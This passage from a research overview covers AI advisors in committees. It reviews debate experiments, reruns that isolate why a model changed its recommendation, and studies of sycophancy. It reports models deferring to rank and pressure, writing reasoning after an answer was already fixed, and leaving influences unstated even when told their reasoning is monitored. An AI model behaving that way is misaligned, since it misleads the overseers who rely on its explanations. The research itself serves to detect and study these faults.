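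When neither side used manipulation, 70.8% of the 72 judges chose the first speaker's suspect. Compared with these plain debates, manipulation didn't help the first speaker but raised the second speaker's share by about 21 percentage points. With so few judges in the plain debates, the difference may be due to chance. Even without manipulation, only about half the judges identified the culprit, which is no better than guessing. Judges also had trouble spotting manipulation. In the manipulated debates, 55% reported noticing biased reasoning, compared with 49% in the plain debates.

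Speaking order appeared to matter more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But this gap could also reflect a difference in difficulty between stories, because that side always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two. Liu and colleagues argue that this design separates order from other influences, but it can't separate order from story difficulty.

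The table shows how accuracy varied among the judges who explained their verdicts. The paper doesn't list the speaking order for each story, but its sample questionnaire and a judge's comment indicate that the true side spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories. The last column comes from the website that published the full stories, where readers could vote on each suspect's guilt.

| Story | True side spoke | Debate judges who were right | Website voters who called the culprit guilty |
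|---|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | First | 72% | 82% |
| The diamond necklace | First | 66% | 58% |
| The leprechaun's trophy | Second | 51% | 88% |
| The missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 66% |

The website votes are some evidence that order mattered. Readers of the full stories found the trophy case the clearest of the four, yet the debate judges did poorly on it. But the judges saw only the facts that the debaters presented, which may have made the case harder. Researchers could settle this by running each story in both orders.

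### Five ways of consulting a judge

Carro and colleagues measured what judges believed before and after a debate. They asked 507 people to judge which of two statements about a scientific development, such as supersonic aircraft, was true. In four of the five set-ups, the judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy wrote three short speeches, at the same time as the other to avoid favouring the second speaker. In the fifth set-up, the judges questioned a single consultant, which argued for an assigned statement whether or not it was true.

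| Set-up | Right at first | Right after the debate or consultation | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was large enough to rule out chance. The discussions added little or nothing. Carro and colleagues also sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when more confident members' votes counted more.

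People who read the plain debate were about 3.3 times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 changed to the right answer, and of the 38 who started out right, 4 changed to the wrong one. Any ratio above 0.7 would have raised the group's accuracy. With a consultant, 16 of 39 people corrected a wrong answer and 18 of 41 abandoned a right one, a ratio of 0.9, which was below the 1.05 that group needed to break even. This is good evidence that an opposing speaker helps people revise selectively. It doesn't show how much better debate is overall, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and the gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance.

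The consultant also made judges more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 with the consultant, and from 58 to 68 in the plain debate. After a debate, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in this experiment, since judges who reported at least 75 were right 74% of the time. But in the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

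The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other large models showed no clear change. All the large models finished far ahead of the people, although the paper's title could suggest that people were the better judges. The models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn from the debates but could still be misled by them. This fits the earlier finding that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

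### What changes in a committee

In both October 2026 experiments, the researchers assigned each debater a side. Committee members choose their own sides, and their choices are evidence. An engineer who is free to say what the sensor shows deserves more trust than a consultant who must defend a false statement half the time. Members can also help the committee by changing their minds, as a works director does by conceding that the sensor reading is genuine, whereas a debater in Irving and colleagues' game loses if it abandons its answer.

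A committee may also have more than two options. If it can close the bridge, keep it open or ban lorries, refuting the case for keeping it open doesn't show that closing it is better than banning lorries. The judge of a two-sided debate never has to make that comparison.

Another rule of the game lets a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, which suits proofs better than evidence. The member who pointed out the effect of damp weather exposed a real flaw in the engineer's case, but the sensor reading still had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so an advisor that dismissed it altogether would be throwing away evidence. Irving and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that opponents can attack only points stated with too much confidence. Committee members could state their confidence in the same way.

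The biggest difference between a formal debate and a committee is that nobody in a committee has to answer a bad argument. Suppose that a debater would attack 90% of unsound arguments and 30% of sound ones. A sound argument is then seven times as likely as an unsound one to go unanswered (70% against 10%). In a committee, where people are tired, polite or short of time, the figures might be 30% and 10%. A sound argument is then only about 1.3 times as likely to go unanswered (90% against 70%), so silence is much weaker evidence that an argument is sound. Even in a debate, an unrefuted argument can be unsound. Michael and colleagues discuss the possibility of obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are too complicated for an opponent to demonstrate.

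### Should the advisor wait for a reply?

After the engineer's report, the advisor's credence in a defect is 0.56, above the threshold of 0.40. It could immediately recommend closing the bridge, or wait until somebody has had a chance to answer. In either case, it should raise its credence as soon as it hears the report.

Waiting would have helped the committee, because the advisor would have heard the remark about damp weather before recommending anything and would not have reversed itself twice. The consultancy results also suggest that people who hear only one side become too sure of it. The committee's members may be in that position when the engineer finishes speaking, and a firm recommendation from the advisor could make them even more sure.

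The advisor can estimate the value of hearing a reply before acting. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will show that the reading came from a different bridge. The credence would then return to 0.30, where the expected harm is 0.90 if the bridge stays open and 1.40 if it closes. Hearing that reply before acting would reduce expected harm by 0.50, so a 20% chance of hearing it reduces expected harm by 0.10 on average.

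The committee also has to weigh this against the harm that delay could cause. At a credence of 0.56, keeping the bridge open carries 0.81 more expected harm than closing it. If that harm builds up evenly over a year, a week's delay adds about 0.016, and the committee could reasonably wait up to six weeks for the reply. But if a flood tonight would bring down a defective bridge, most of the harm could happen before anyone answers, so the advisor should recommend closing the bridge immediately.

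Strictly requiring the advisor to wait for a reply has other faults. Opponents of a closure could block it by saying nothing, so the advisor should ask for a reply and stop waiting if none comes within a set time. The rule also protects whichever recommendation came first, unless the advisor seeks replies to the arguments for its current position too. Finally, the rule gives the last word to whoever replies. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to favour the side that spoke last. Those models are old, but a committee that hasn't tested its own advisor for this bias should let the engineer respond before asking for a recommendation.

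When there is no time for that, the advisor can look for an option that is easy to undo. It could recommend closing the bridge for the night and reopening it in the morning if someone shows that the reading was false.

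## How can an observer tell what caused a change of recommendation?

Suppose the advisor recommends keeping the bridge open. The engineer then presents the sensor reading and calls for closing the bridge. A senior city official who knows nothing about bridges also calls for closing it, three times. The advisor then recommends closing the bridge and says the sensor reading persuaded it.

The change is warranted because the reading raises the credence to 0.56, above the threshold of 0.40. But the official may still have caused the change, and if so, the advisor might also follow the official when the official is wrong. An observer can't tell from the transcript whether the official caused it, but can find out more by rerunning the discussion with one thing changed.

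### Matched reruns

The observer copies the transcript up to the point where the advisor switched and changes one thing in each copy. The observer then runs the same model on each copy many times, with the same instructions and settings, because its answers vary from run to run. One copy, the re-ask control, leaves out the new speeches and repeats the chair's question. It measures how often the advisor would have changed its recommendation without those speeches.

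The figures in this table are invented. They assume 200 runs of each version.

| Version of the discussion | Runs ending in "close it" | What the observer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | – |
| Re-ask control, with no new speeches | 8% | The speeches caused at least nine in ten of the changes |
| Official speaks before the engineer | 79% | No clear effect of order |
| Official's title replaced with "committee member" | 49% | The title had a large effect |
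| Official makes the point once instead of three times | 75% | Any effect of repetition is too small to detect |
| Sensor reading kept, both calls to close removed | 35% | The reading had some effect by itself |
| Both calls to close kept, sensor reading removed | 52% | The calls to close had more effect than the reading |

With 200 runs per version, differences of less than about 8 to 10 points could easily be due to chance. The "nine in ten" figure comes from comparing the top two rows. If 8% of runs change without the speeches, then at most 8 of the 82 points represent changes that would have happened anyway.

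The advisor's explanation is only partly true. The sensor reading alone justifies closing the bridge, so a sound advisor would recommend closing it in every run that kept only the reading. This advisor did so in 35% of them. The title of someone with no relevant knowledge added 33 percentage points. The last row is weaker evidence against the advisor, since an engineer's call to close the bridge deserves some weight even without the data.

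The observer needs to edit the speech carefully, because "The reading points to a serious defect" implies a conclusion even without "so we should close the bridge". The observer should also try a version in which the official argues for keeping the bridge open. If the advisor then recommends keeping it open more often, it is following the official. If it again moves towards closing the bridge, something else about the speech is responsible.

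A committee with three or more options can use a quicker check. If the speakers caused the change, the advisor should usually switch to the option they named, whereas if the advisor is merely unstable, its changes should be spread across the other options. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested the first prediction on 23 models facing a group that unanimously backed a wrong answer. When models abandoned a right answer, they switched to the group's answer 83.6% of the time on general exam questions and 89.4% of the time on graduate-level science questions. The check can't show whether the advisor was responding to a speaker's argument or to the speaker's rank.

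### Instability, verdicts and reasoning

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports reruns of this kind on a large scale. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions independently. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions, starting each time from its first answer. It reconsidered once alone, once after seeing the other copies' answers, and once after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

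The table sorts the resulting 5,200 cases.

| Behaviour | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Stable alone, but adopted another copy's answer after seeing only answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Stable in both of those versions, but adopted another copy's answer after reading its reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |
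| Changed in some other way | 143 | – | – | – |
| Never changed | 1,687 | – | – | – |

GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers when it reconsidered them alone. Copies of the model made 2,436 changes after seeing each other's answers, and in 55% of those cases the copy also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Without this control, an observer would have attributed all 2,436 changes to the group.

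The changes that required reasoning were no better than the others. Slightly more of them went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, though the difference could be due to chance. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies read each other's reasoning or reconsidered alone.

These categories are imprecise because each copy ran only once in each version. A copy that kept its answer when reconsidering alone might have changed it on another try, so some of the 960 cases may also be instability. The 37% applies only to questions on which the copies already disagreed, where one would expect GPT-4o to be unsure.

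Among other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% after seeing the other copies' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to change its own. An observer therefore can't measure the share of changes the group caused by subtracting the rate alone from the rate in the group, because the result for Qwen3-Plus would be negative.

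### Choosing a fair comparison

The wording of the re-ask control affects the result. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its own earlier answers. It changed 8.8% of them when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. An observer should therefore repeat the chair's exact question.

Replacement text can also have its own effect. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, wrote 36 scenarios in which they could add relevant evidence, pressure from an interested person, both or neither. To measure the effect of pressure, they compared each version containing it with one in which the same person applied none. When the person in the comparison version encouraged the model to judge by the evidence, pressure appeared to push the small model Qwen3-8B away from the answer the person wanted. When the person instead gave no guidance, the same pressure appeared to push the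 model towards that answer. The results differed because the encouragement itself changed the model's behaviour, which changed the baseline.

The form of the question also matters. Guo and Cui scored each effect from −1 to 1, where 1 means the added text always moved the answer in the direction the text favoured.

| What Qwen3-8B had to give | Effect of evidence | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|
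| A verdict on the claim (support, oppose or uncertain) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| A recommended action, on a five-step scale | −0.04 (could be chance) | 0.18 |

An observer might conclude that this model followed the evidence if they asked it whether the bridge was defective, but that it followed pressure if they asked what the city should do. Since a committee acts on the recommendation, the observer should ask for a recommendation in the reruns, and ask separately for the model's credence that the bridge is defective.

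Reruns should also use the same reasoning mode that the model used in the meeting. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found that when models reasoned before deciding whom to treat first in an emergency, social pressure had 65% less effect on average, but worked examples in the prompt had more than three times as much effect as they did without reasoning.

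### Scoring an argument apart from its effect

Even if reruns show that an argument caused the change, the observer still has to judge whether the argument was good. Hao and colleagues gave three models a fixed wrong answer with different kinds of support. They chose 500 cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the rates at which models were misled are higher than in ordinary debates.

| Support for the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
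|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A statement that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that doesn't address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Text that didn't help solve the problem persuaded GPT-4o more than a bare statement did, but made DeepSeek's model more sceptical. An observer therefore can't judge an argument's quality by how much it persuades a model. The observer needs a separate score for quality, and there are three main ways to get one.

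Experts can rate the arguments. They should read each one without the speaker's name and without knowing whether the advisor changed its recommendation. This method suits real meetings, where nobody knows the exact probabilities. But experts can be swayed by good writing too, and they may share a mistaken assumption.

They also agree more easily on an argument's direction than on its strength. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes an earlier project in which people's probability ratings of the same sentences correlated at about 0.70. Another team found in a pilot that people struggled to agree on probabilities, so it asked them to compare two options instead. An observer could likewise ask the experts which of two arguments is stronger.

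In an artificial task with known probabilities, an observer can use the likelihood ratio to calculate exactly how far the model should have moved, then compare that with how far it did move. In the four-button game that Guiomar and colleagues used, for example, a red result multiplies the odds by 1.8, however confidently somebody reports it. Real meetings seldom supply the probabilities this method needs. The method also doesn't account for good arguments that bring no new data, such as the remark about page 14 of the meeting papers.

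Formal argument graphs don't need probabilities. OMOUAI, Vasileiou and colleagues' system, computes each argument's strength without using the speaker's rank. But a language model supplies many of the arguments and their starting scores, so a persuasive argument can still get a high score for the wrong reasons.

The choice of formula matters too, and users of OMOUAI can switch between several. Suppose the claim that the bridge should close starts at 0.5, with one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and one attacking argument of strength 0.4. A formula called DF-QuAD moves the claim towards 1 by the difference between the two strengths:

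0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70

The quadratic energy model, another of the available formulas, gives small differences less effect:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4² / (1 + 0.4²) = 0.57

Neither number is the probability of a defect, and the graph doesn't show which formula is right. A graph is better for tracing how a result came about than for judging how strong an argument is.

### Answers that come before the reasons

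If a model reaches its recommendation by writing out its reasoning, that reasoning should be a useful record of why the recommendation changed. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested whether models decide this way during debates.

MAD Bench is a set of 2,400 questions divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety (such as whether to refuse a harmful request). There are reference answers for 1,700 of the questions. For the other 700, a changed answer shows that the model was influenced, but not whether it improved. Some questions come in several versions that differ in one respect, such as who is asking.

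Three copies of a model answered each question independently, then debated for three rounds, each reading the others' latest responses before answering again. In the control, called reflection, the copies answered the same questions for the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier responses. The difference between the two conditions shows what seeing the other copies' responses contributed beyond extra time to think.

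To find out when a copy settled on its new answer, the researchers made it choose an option right after it read the messages, before it wrote any reasoning. They then compared this choice with the answer it gave after reasoning in full. The table covers only responses in which the copy changed its previous answer.

| Model | New answer already fixed, after debate | New answer already fixed, after reflection |
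|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Reasoning rarely reversed an early decision to switch. When copies kept their previous answer, the forced choice already matched it 97% to 99% of the time.

The researchers also inserted text before Qwen's forced choice. Neutral filler left the gap between debate and reflection intact at 47 points, so extra length doesn't explain it. Reasoning copied from a different question shrank the gap to 5 points, but this result is harder to interpret because the gap shrank mainly through a rise in the reflection figure to 48%.

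A copy that decided early may still have weighed the others' arguments, since it had read them before the interruption and could have considered them without writing anything. Other reruns support this. When Qwen saw only another copy's answer, its odds of choosing that answer over its own rose by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 3.7 when it saw only the reasoning. The interruption experiment does show that the reasoning a copy wrote afterwards was often not the process that produced its answer.

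Batra and colleagues also relabeled another copy's text as the reader's own earlier opinion. This multiplied the odds that the reader would give that text's answer by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model, while moving the text had almost no effect. An advisor's past recommendations may therefore carry extra weight when they stay in the transcript.

In another test, the researchers described the source of a message as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of the source's answer.

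| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From member of the public to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| From poor to strong track record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

A professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description. A sensible listener would also give the professor less weight, but this pattern isn't universal. Claude Sonnet 4 barely responded to a good record in Tang and Lin's experiment.

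Looking inside a model can mislead an observer about why its recommendation changed. The researchers could tell from Qwen's internal signals whether the source was a professor, although that fact hardly affected its answer. They also blocked attention from later text to the other copies' messages. This removed the messages' entire effect in Llama and Gemma but only 80% of it in Qwen, which also passes information forward by another route.

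Debate made the groups agree more without making them much more accurate. Compared with a vote on the copies' first answers, accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma, and Llama's gain of 0.5 could be due to chance. Unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

In a longer test of twelve rounds, three debating copies ended up equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters on questions where they had initially disagreed, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. A chair who asks three copies of the advisor to discuss and confirm a change will therefore learn little from their agreement. All three models tested are small, and a larger advisor might rely more on the reasoning it writes.

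### The advisor's own account

These results are a reason to treat the advisor's explanation as a hypothesis. If the advisor cites the sensor reading, the observer can delete the reading and rerun the discussion. If the advisor still recommends closing as often as before, the reading was not needed for the change.

An observer can't identify the bad changes by the model's confidence either. When the models that Hu and Qu tested switched from a right answer to a wrong one, they gave the wrong one an average probability of 0.92. Even when a panel of experts had endorsed the wrong answer, the models justified it purely by the subject matter of the question in 76% of their explanations.

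Models that reason at length before answering are more open about outside influence, but mostly in their reasoning, which users may not see. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) inserted hints into exam questions for 12 reasoning models and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a person's opinion (53.9%), and both kinds of appeal are common in meetings.

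A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their visible answers. These figures are approximate because different ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Still, a committee that wants to know what influenced its advisor should ask for the full reasoning as well as the answer.

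The cause of a change may be especially hard to identify from a meeting transcript. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences and then a two-sided question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. For answers that matched the user's preference, it counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to suit the user.

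All 15 models stated this less often when the preference came from a retrieved document than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from material such as emails. An advisor often learns members' preferences from a document in which nobody states them outright. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

Some of the missing statements were probably missing because there was no influence to disclose, not because the model concealed it. Answers matched the user's preference in only 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition, so a model may often have agreed with the user without being influenced. Rerunning the cases with the preference removed or reversed would help separate influence from coincidence.

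### Comparing the advisor with its own probabilities

BASIL compares a model's final credence with the one its own estimates imply, so an observer can check the advisor without relying on its explanation. Suppose the advisor's estimates imply a credence of 0.56 that there is a defect after the sensor reading. It reports 0.58 when nobody gives an opinion, 0.62 when an unnamed person believes there is a defect, and 0.75 when the chair says "I believe there is a defect". The rise from 0.62 to 0.75 comes from who holds the opinion, and 0.75 is 0.19 above what the advisor's own estimates support.

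When Atwell and colleagues replaced the third party with the user, the odds rose by an average factor of 3.2 in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, but only 1.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5. The effect on consistency depended on how the model already handled evidence. If it normally reacted too little, the user's opinion often pushed it closer to the figure its own estimates implied, which the researchers call being right for the wrong reason. A smaller error therefore does not prove that a model has become less sycophantic.

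The result also depends on how the observer asks for the probabilities. Atwell and colleagues got less consistent answers when they asked models how many times out of ten they would call a claim true than when they asked for a probability directly. Jhang found that models asked for a single estimate often gave 0% or 100%. An advisor that starts at 100% can't go higher, so even strong new supporting evidence will seem to have had no effect. In 13 of the 15 set-ups that Jhang tested, models also changed their estimates less when a fact came with "someone said that" than when the prompt presented it as something they had learned. It is reasonable to give hearsay less weight, but the observer must then keep this wording the same across reruns.

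Passing the test shows only that the advisor's probabilities are consistent with one another. An advisor that has no information about the effect of damp weather would pass with a credence of 0.56, although the correct figure is 0.39 and the advisor should recommend keeping the bridge open. Failing is more informative, because if the probabilities contradict one another, at least one must be wrong.

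An advisor can also make a sycophantic change look consistent by adjusting its estimates afterwards. To justify raising its probability that the bridge is defective from 0.30 to 0.80 because the works director calls it unsafe, the advisor needs a likelihood ratio of about 9.3. It could get that ratio by claiming that the director would say this about 56% of defective bridges and 6% of sound ones. The observer should ask for those estimates before the director speaks, and compare them with the director's past judgements if the city has kept a record.

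## Does making an advisor harder to sway make it harder to correct?

Many of the experiments described so far show models giving way too easily. Several studies from 2026 found that the usual ways of making models firmer also make them worse at accepting good corrections. These studies measure both resistance, how often a model keeps a correct answer when pushed toward a wrong one, and receptivity, how often it accepts a correct answer after making a mistake.

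### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines for how their models should behave. OpenAI announced its newest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against the opposite fault, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI was blunter in February 2025, when it wrote that its assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" and could politely push back.

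According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), giving a deliberately vague answer just to placate people falls short of honesty. Amanda Askell of Anthropic says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that it is fine for the model "to say something that's hard to hear" because doing so shows care for the person.

These passages concern one person talking to one model, and the rules for conflicting instructions also fit that case best. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of developers, who build applications, and developers' instructions above users'. All users share one role, as Yang and colleagues noted of the usual training format. When two instructions from that role conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version leaves this ranking fundamentally unchanged.

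The rule suits one person who changes their mind, but if each committee member's speech reached the model as a user message, the last member to give an instruction would overrule the others. If the software instead supplied the transcript as quoted text, the model would not have to follow any instructions in it. Neither arrangement determines how much the model should believe five members who agree, or one who disagrees with the other four.

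### Firm with users, firm with experts

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a false belief stated by a user sways a model in much the same way as any other information in its context, although people often describe sycophancy as a wish to please the user. They gave four models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, hard multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly. They added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and varied the sentence's source. The models had to reply with only the letter of an option.

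The models followed the user more often than an unnamed third party, but they followed experts, textbooks and a lookup tool more often than the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the source.

The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how far the models moved towards the user's answer, although a side task confirmed that they could identify who would see it. Training on people's approval may still have created this habit, even though it persisted when only the grader would see the answer.

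In the next test, the suggested answer was wrong for the half of the questions that the model had first answered correctly, and right for the half it had first answered incorrectly.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A committee that tested only for deference to users would strongly prefer Opus 5. But when a credible source gave it the right answer, Opus 5 corrected at most 54% of its mistakes, and that assumes all its changes in the last column were corrections. Sonnet 5 has the opposite problem, accepting wrong answers from the credible source almost as readily as right ones. To average 98%, it must have followed the source at least 96% of the time in each half.

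One instruction against sycophancy told the model to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing, and another told it not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back. Both made models less sycophantic, but also less likely to adopt a credible source's answer, although neither mentioned other sources. Across the frontier models, these two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

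In Llama 3.1 8B, the first instruction cut the share of right answers the model abandoned under a user's influence from 57% to 22%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on a general exam from 57% to 36%. The instruction helped much less when the user gave a reason, even an empty one such as a claim that the wording ruled out the other choices. In those cases, it reduced how often the model gave way from 90% to 79%. Committee members usually give some reason for their views, so an instruction that works against bare assertions may do little in a meeting.

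### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues also looked for a cause inside two small models. They collected 512 cases in which each model gave way to a user who offered no evidence, and estimated how much each weight (parameter) contributed to this behaviour. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and set 1,000 of the billions of remaining weights to zero.

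Both models became less sycophantic, including on new questions and wordings, and their general abilities changed little. Setting 1,000 randomly chosen similar weights to zero had almost no effect on sycophancy. But removing the targeted weights also weakened the effect of useful corrections, although the researchers had not used such corrections to choose the weights. The table shows how far an assertion moved the log odds of the answer it named, before and after the targeted removal.

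| Model | User asserts a wrong answer | Reliable source asserts the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 → 3.6 | 6.1 → 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 → 9.4 | 24.9 → 18.7 |

Llama lost more of its useful movement (53%) than of its sycophantic movement (35%). Qwen did better, losing 25% and 42%.

The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, and 30% to 39% of the chosen weights matched the original set. By comparison, the match was 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples, and about 1% when they selected weights for factual recall. The two behaviours therefore share some weights but not all, so a more precise intervention may be possible.

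Removing the weights did not consistently reduce other kinds of sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's poem. A committee can't assume an advisor that criticises a draft frankly will also stand by a correct recommendation.

### Six instructions and one frontier

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* tested the trade-off in 23 open models. Each model first answered alone, then faced a group that unanimously backed a different answer, which was sometimes right. When the group was wrong, the models switched from a right answer to the group's answer 22.8% of the time on a general exam, 54.8% on graduate-level science and 71.0% on questions that required recalling an isolated fact.

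The researchers then tried six ways of reducing this, four from earlier work and two of their own. Five required an immediate answer, and all five lowered receptivity on the general exam. The strongest earlier method, called Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. One of the researchers' own methods was an instruction to decide on the merits and change the answer only for a reason the model could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points but still lowered receptivity by 10.7.

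Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on who is usually right. When an advisor and a group disagree and one of them is right, reflection improves the advisor's accuracy only if the advisor is the one who is right more than about 66% of the time (15.3 / 23.2). A committee of engineers with a mediocre advisor would be worse off with reflection.

The researchers plotted resistance against receptivity for the five methods and the untreated models. On each of the three sets of questions, the six points lay fairly close to a downward line, which the researchers call a frontier (R² between 0.80 and 0.90). Six points are few, but the same downward slope appeared within 22 of the 23 models on the general exam and within all 23 on the other two sets.

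The sixth method had the model work through the question step by step before committing to an answer. This raised both the share of right answers it kept and the share of wrong answers it corrected, but only in subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics. An advisor that ignored the question and adopted the group's answer at random 30% of the time would keep 70% of its right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. The two figures add up to 100 at any rate of random switching, so a sum above 100 shows that a model changes its answer more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

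| General exam | Resistance | Receptivity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects that allow derivation, no method | 70.7% | 62.9% | 133.6 |
| Same subjects, reasoning first | 77.9% | 72.5% | 150.4 |
| Subjects that depend on recall, no method | 76.3% | 57.9% | 134.2 |
| Same subjects, reasoning first | 77.1% | 56.7% | 133.8 |

The researchers divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, which weakens the result, but a second person using only the written rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. On the graduate-level science questions, having the models reason first raised resistance and lowered receptivity, as the other methods did. Those questions can also be solved by derivation, but the models averaged only 36.9% on them and so rarely completed a derivation. A stronger model might benefit from reasoning first on these questions. All 23 models had at most 70 billion parameters,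 and the researchers switched off any separate reasoning mode for the five immediate methods.

When one dissenter in an otherwise wrong group gave the right answer, models abandoned their own right answers 7.5 points less often on the general exam. Adding a devil's advocate who gave a second wrong answer made no clear difference. The dissenter seems to have helped by supplying the right answer rather than just by disagreeing.

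### Training on pressure and on evidence

If firmness and openness share some mechanisms, it makes sense to train a model on both. Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal did this in 2024, using dialogues in which persuasion sometimes led a model to a better answer and sometimes to a worse one. They found that training on only one kind of dialogue made models worse at handling the other, while training on both gave the best overall results. Training on both also improved debates between a stronger and a weaker model. Before the training, which model answered first could determine whose answer the team followed, but afterwards the order mattered less.

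*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on four small models and four sets of questions. If a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. If it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note that supported the right answer. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to the user's unsupported suggestion 70.5% of the time on average and used the note to correct itself 60.7% of the time.

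The researchers trained each model on pairs of responses, with one marked as better. Some pairs taught it to keep a right answer under pressure, and others taught it to accept evidence. Training to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12 it also made the model worse at using evidence. The largest loss was on a fact-checking set, where Llama 3.1 8B yielded to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often but also corrected itself 53.7 percentage points less often after a reference note.

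Training on both kinds of pair did better, improving both behaviours in nine of the 16 combinations. For example, on questions about little-known people and works, Llama 3.1 8B gave way 46.9 points less often and used the reference note 13.5 points more often. The failures were concentrated in Qwen3-8B, which gave way only 17.1% of the time before training. Joint training made it give way more often on three of the four question sets, so this training may be riskier for a model that already seldom gives way.

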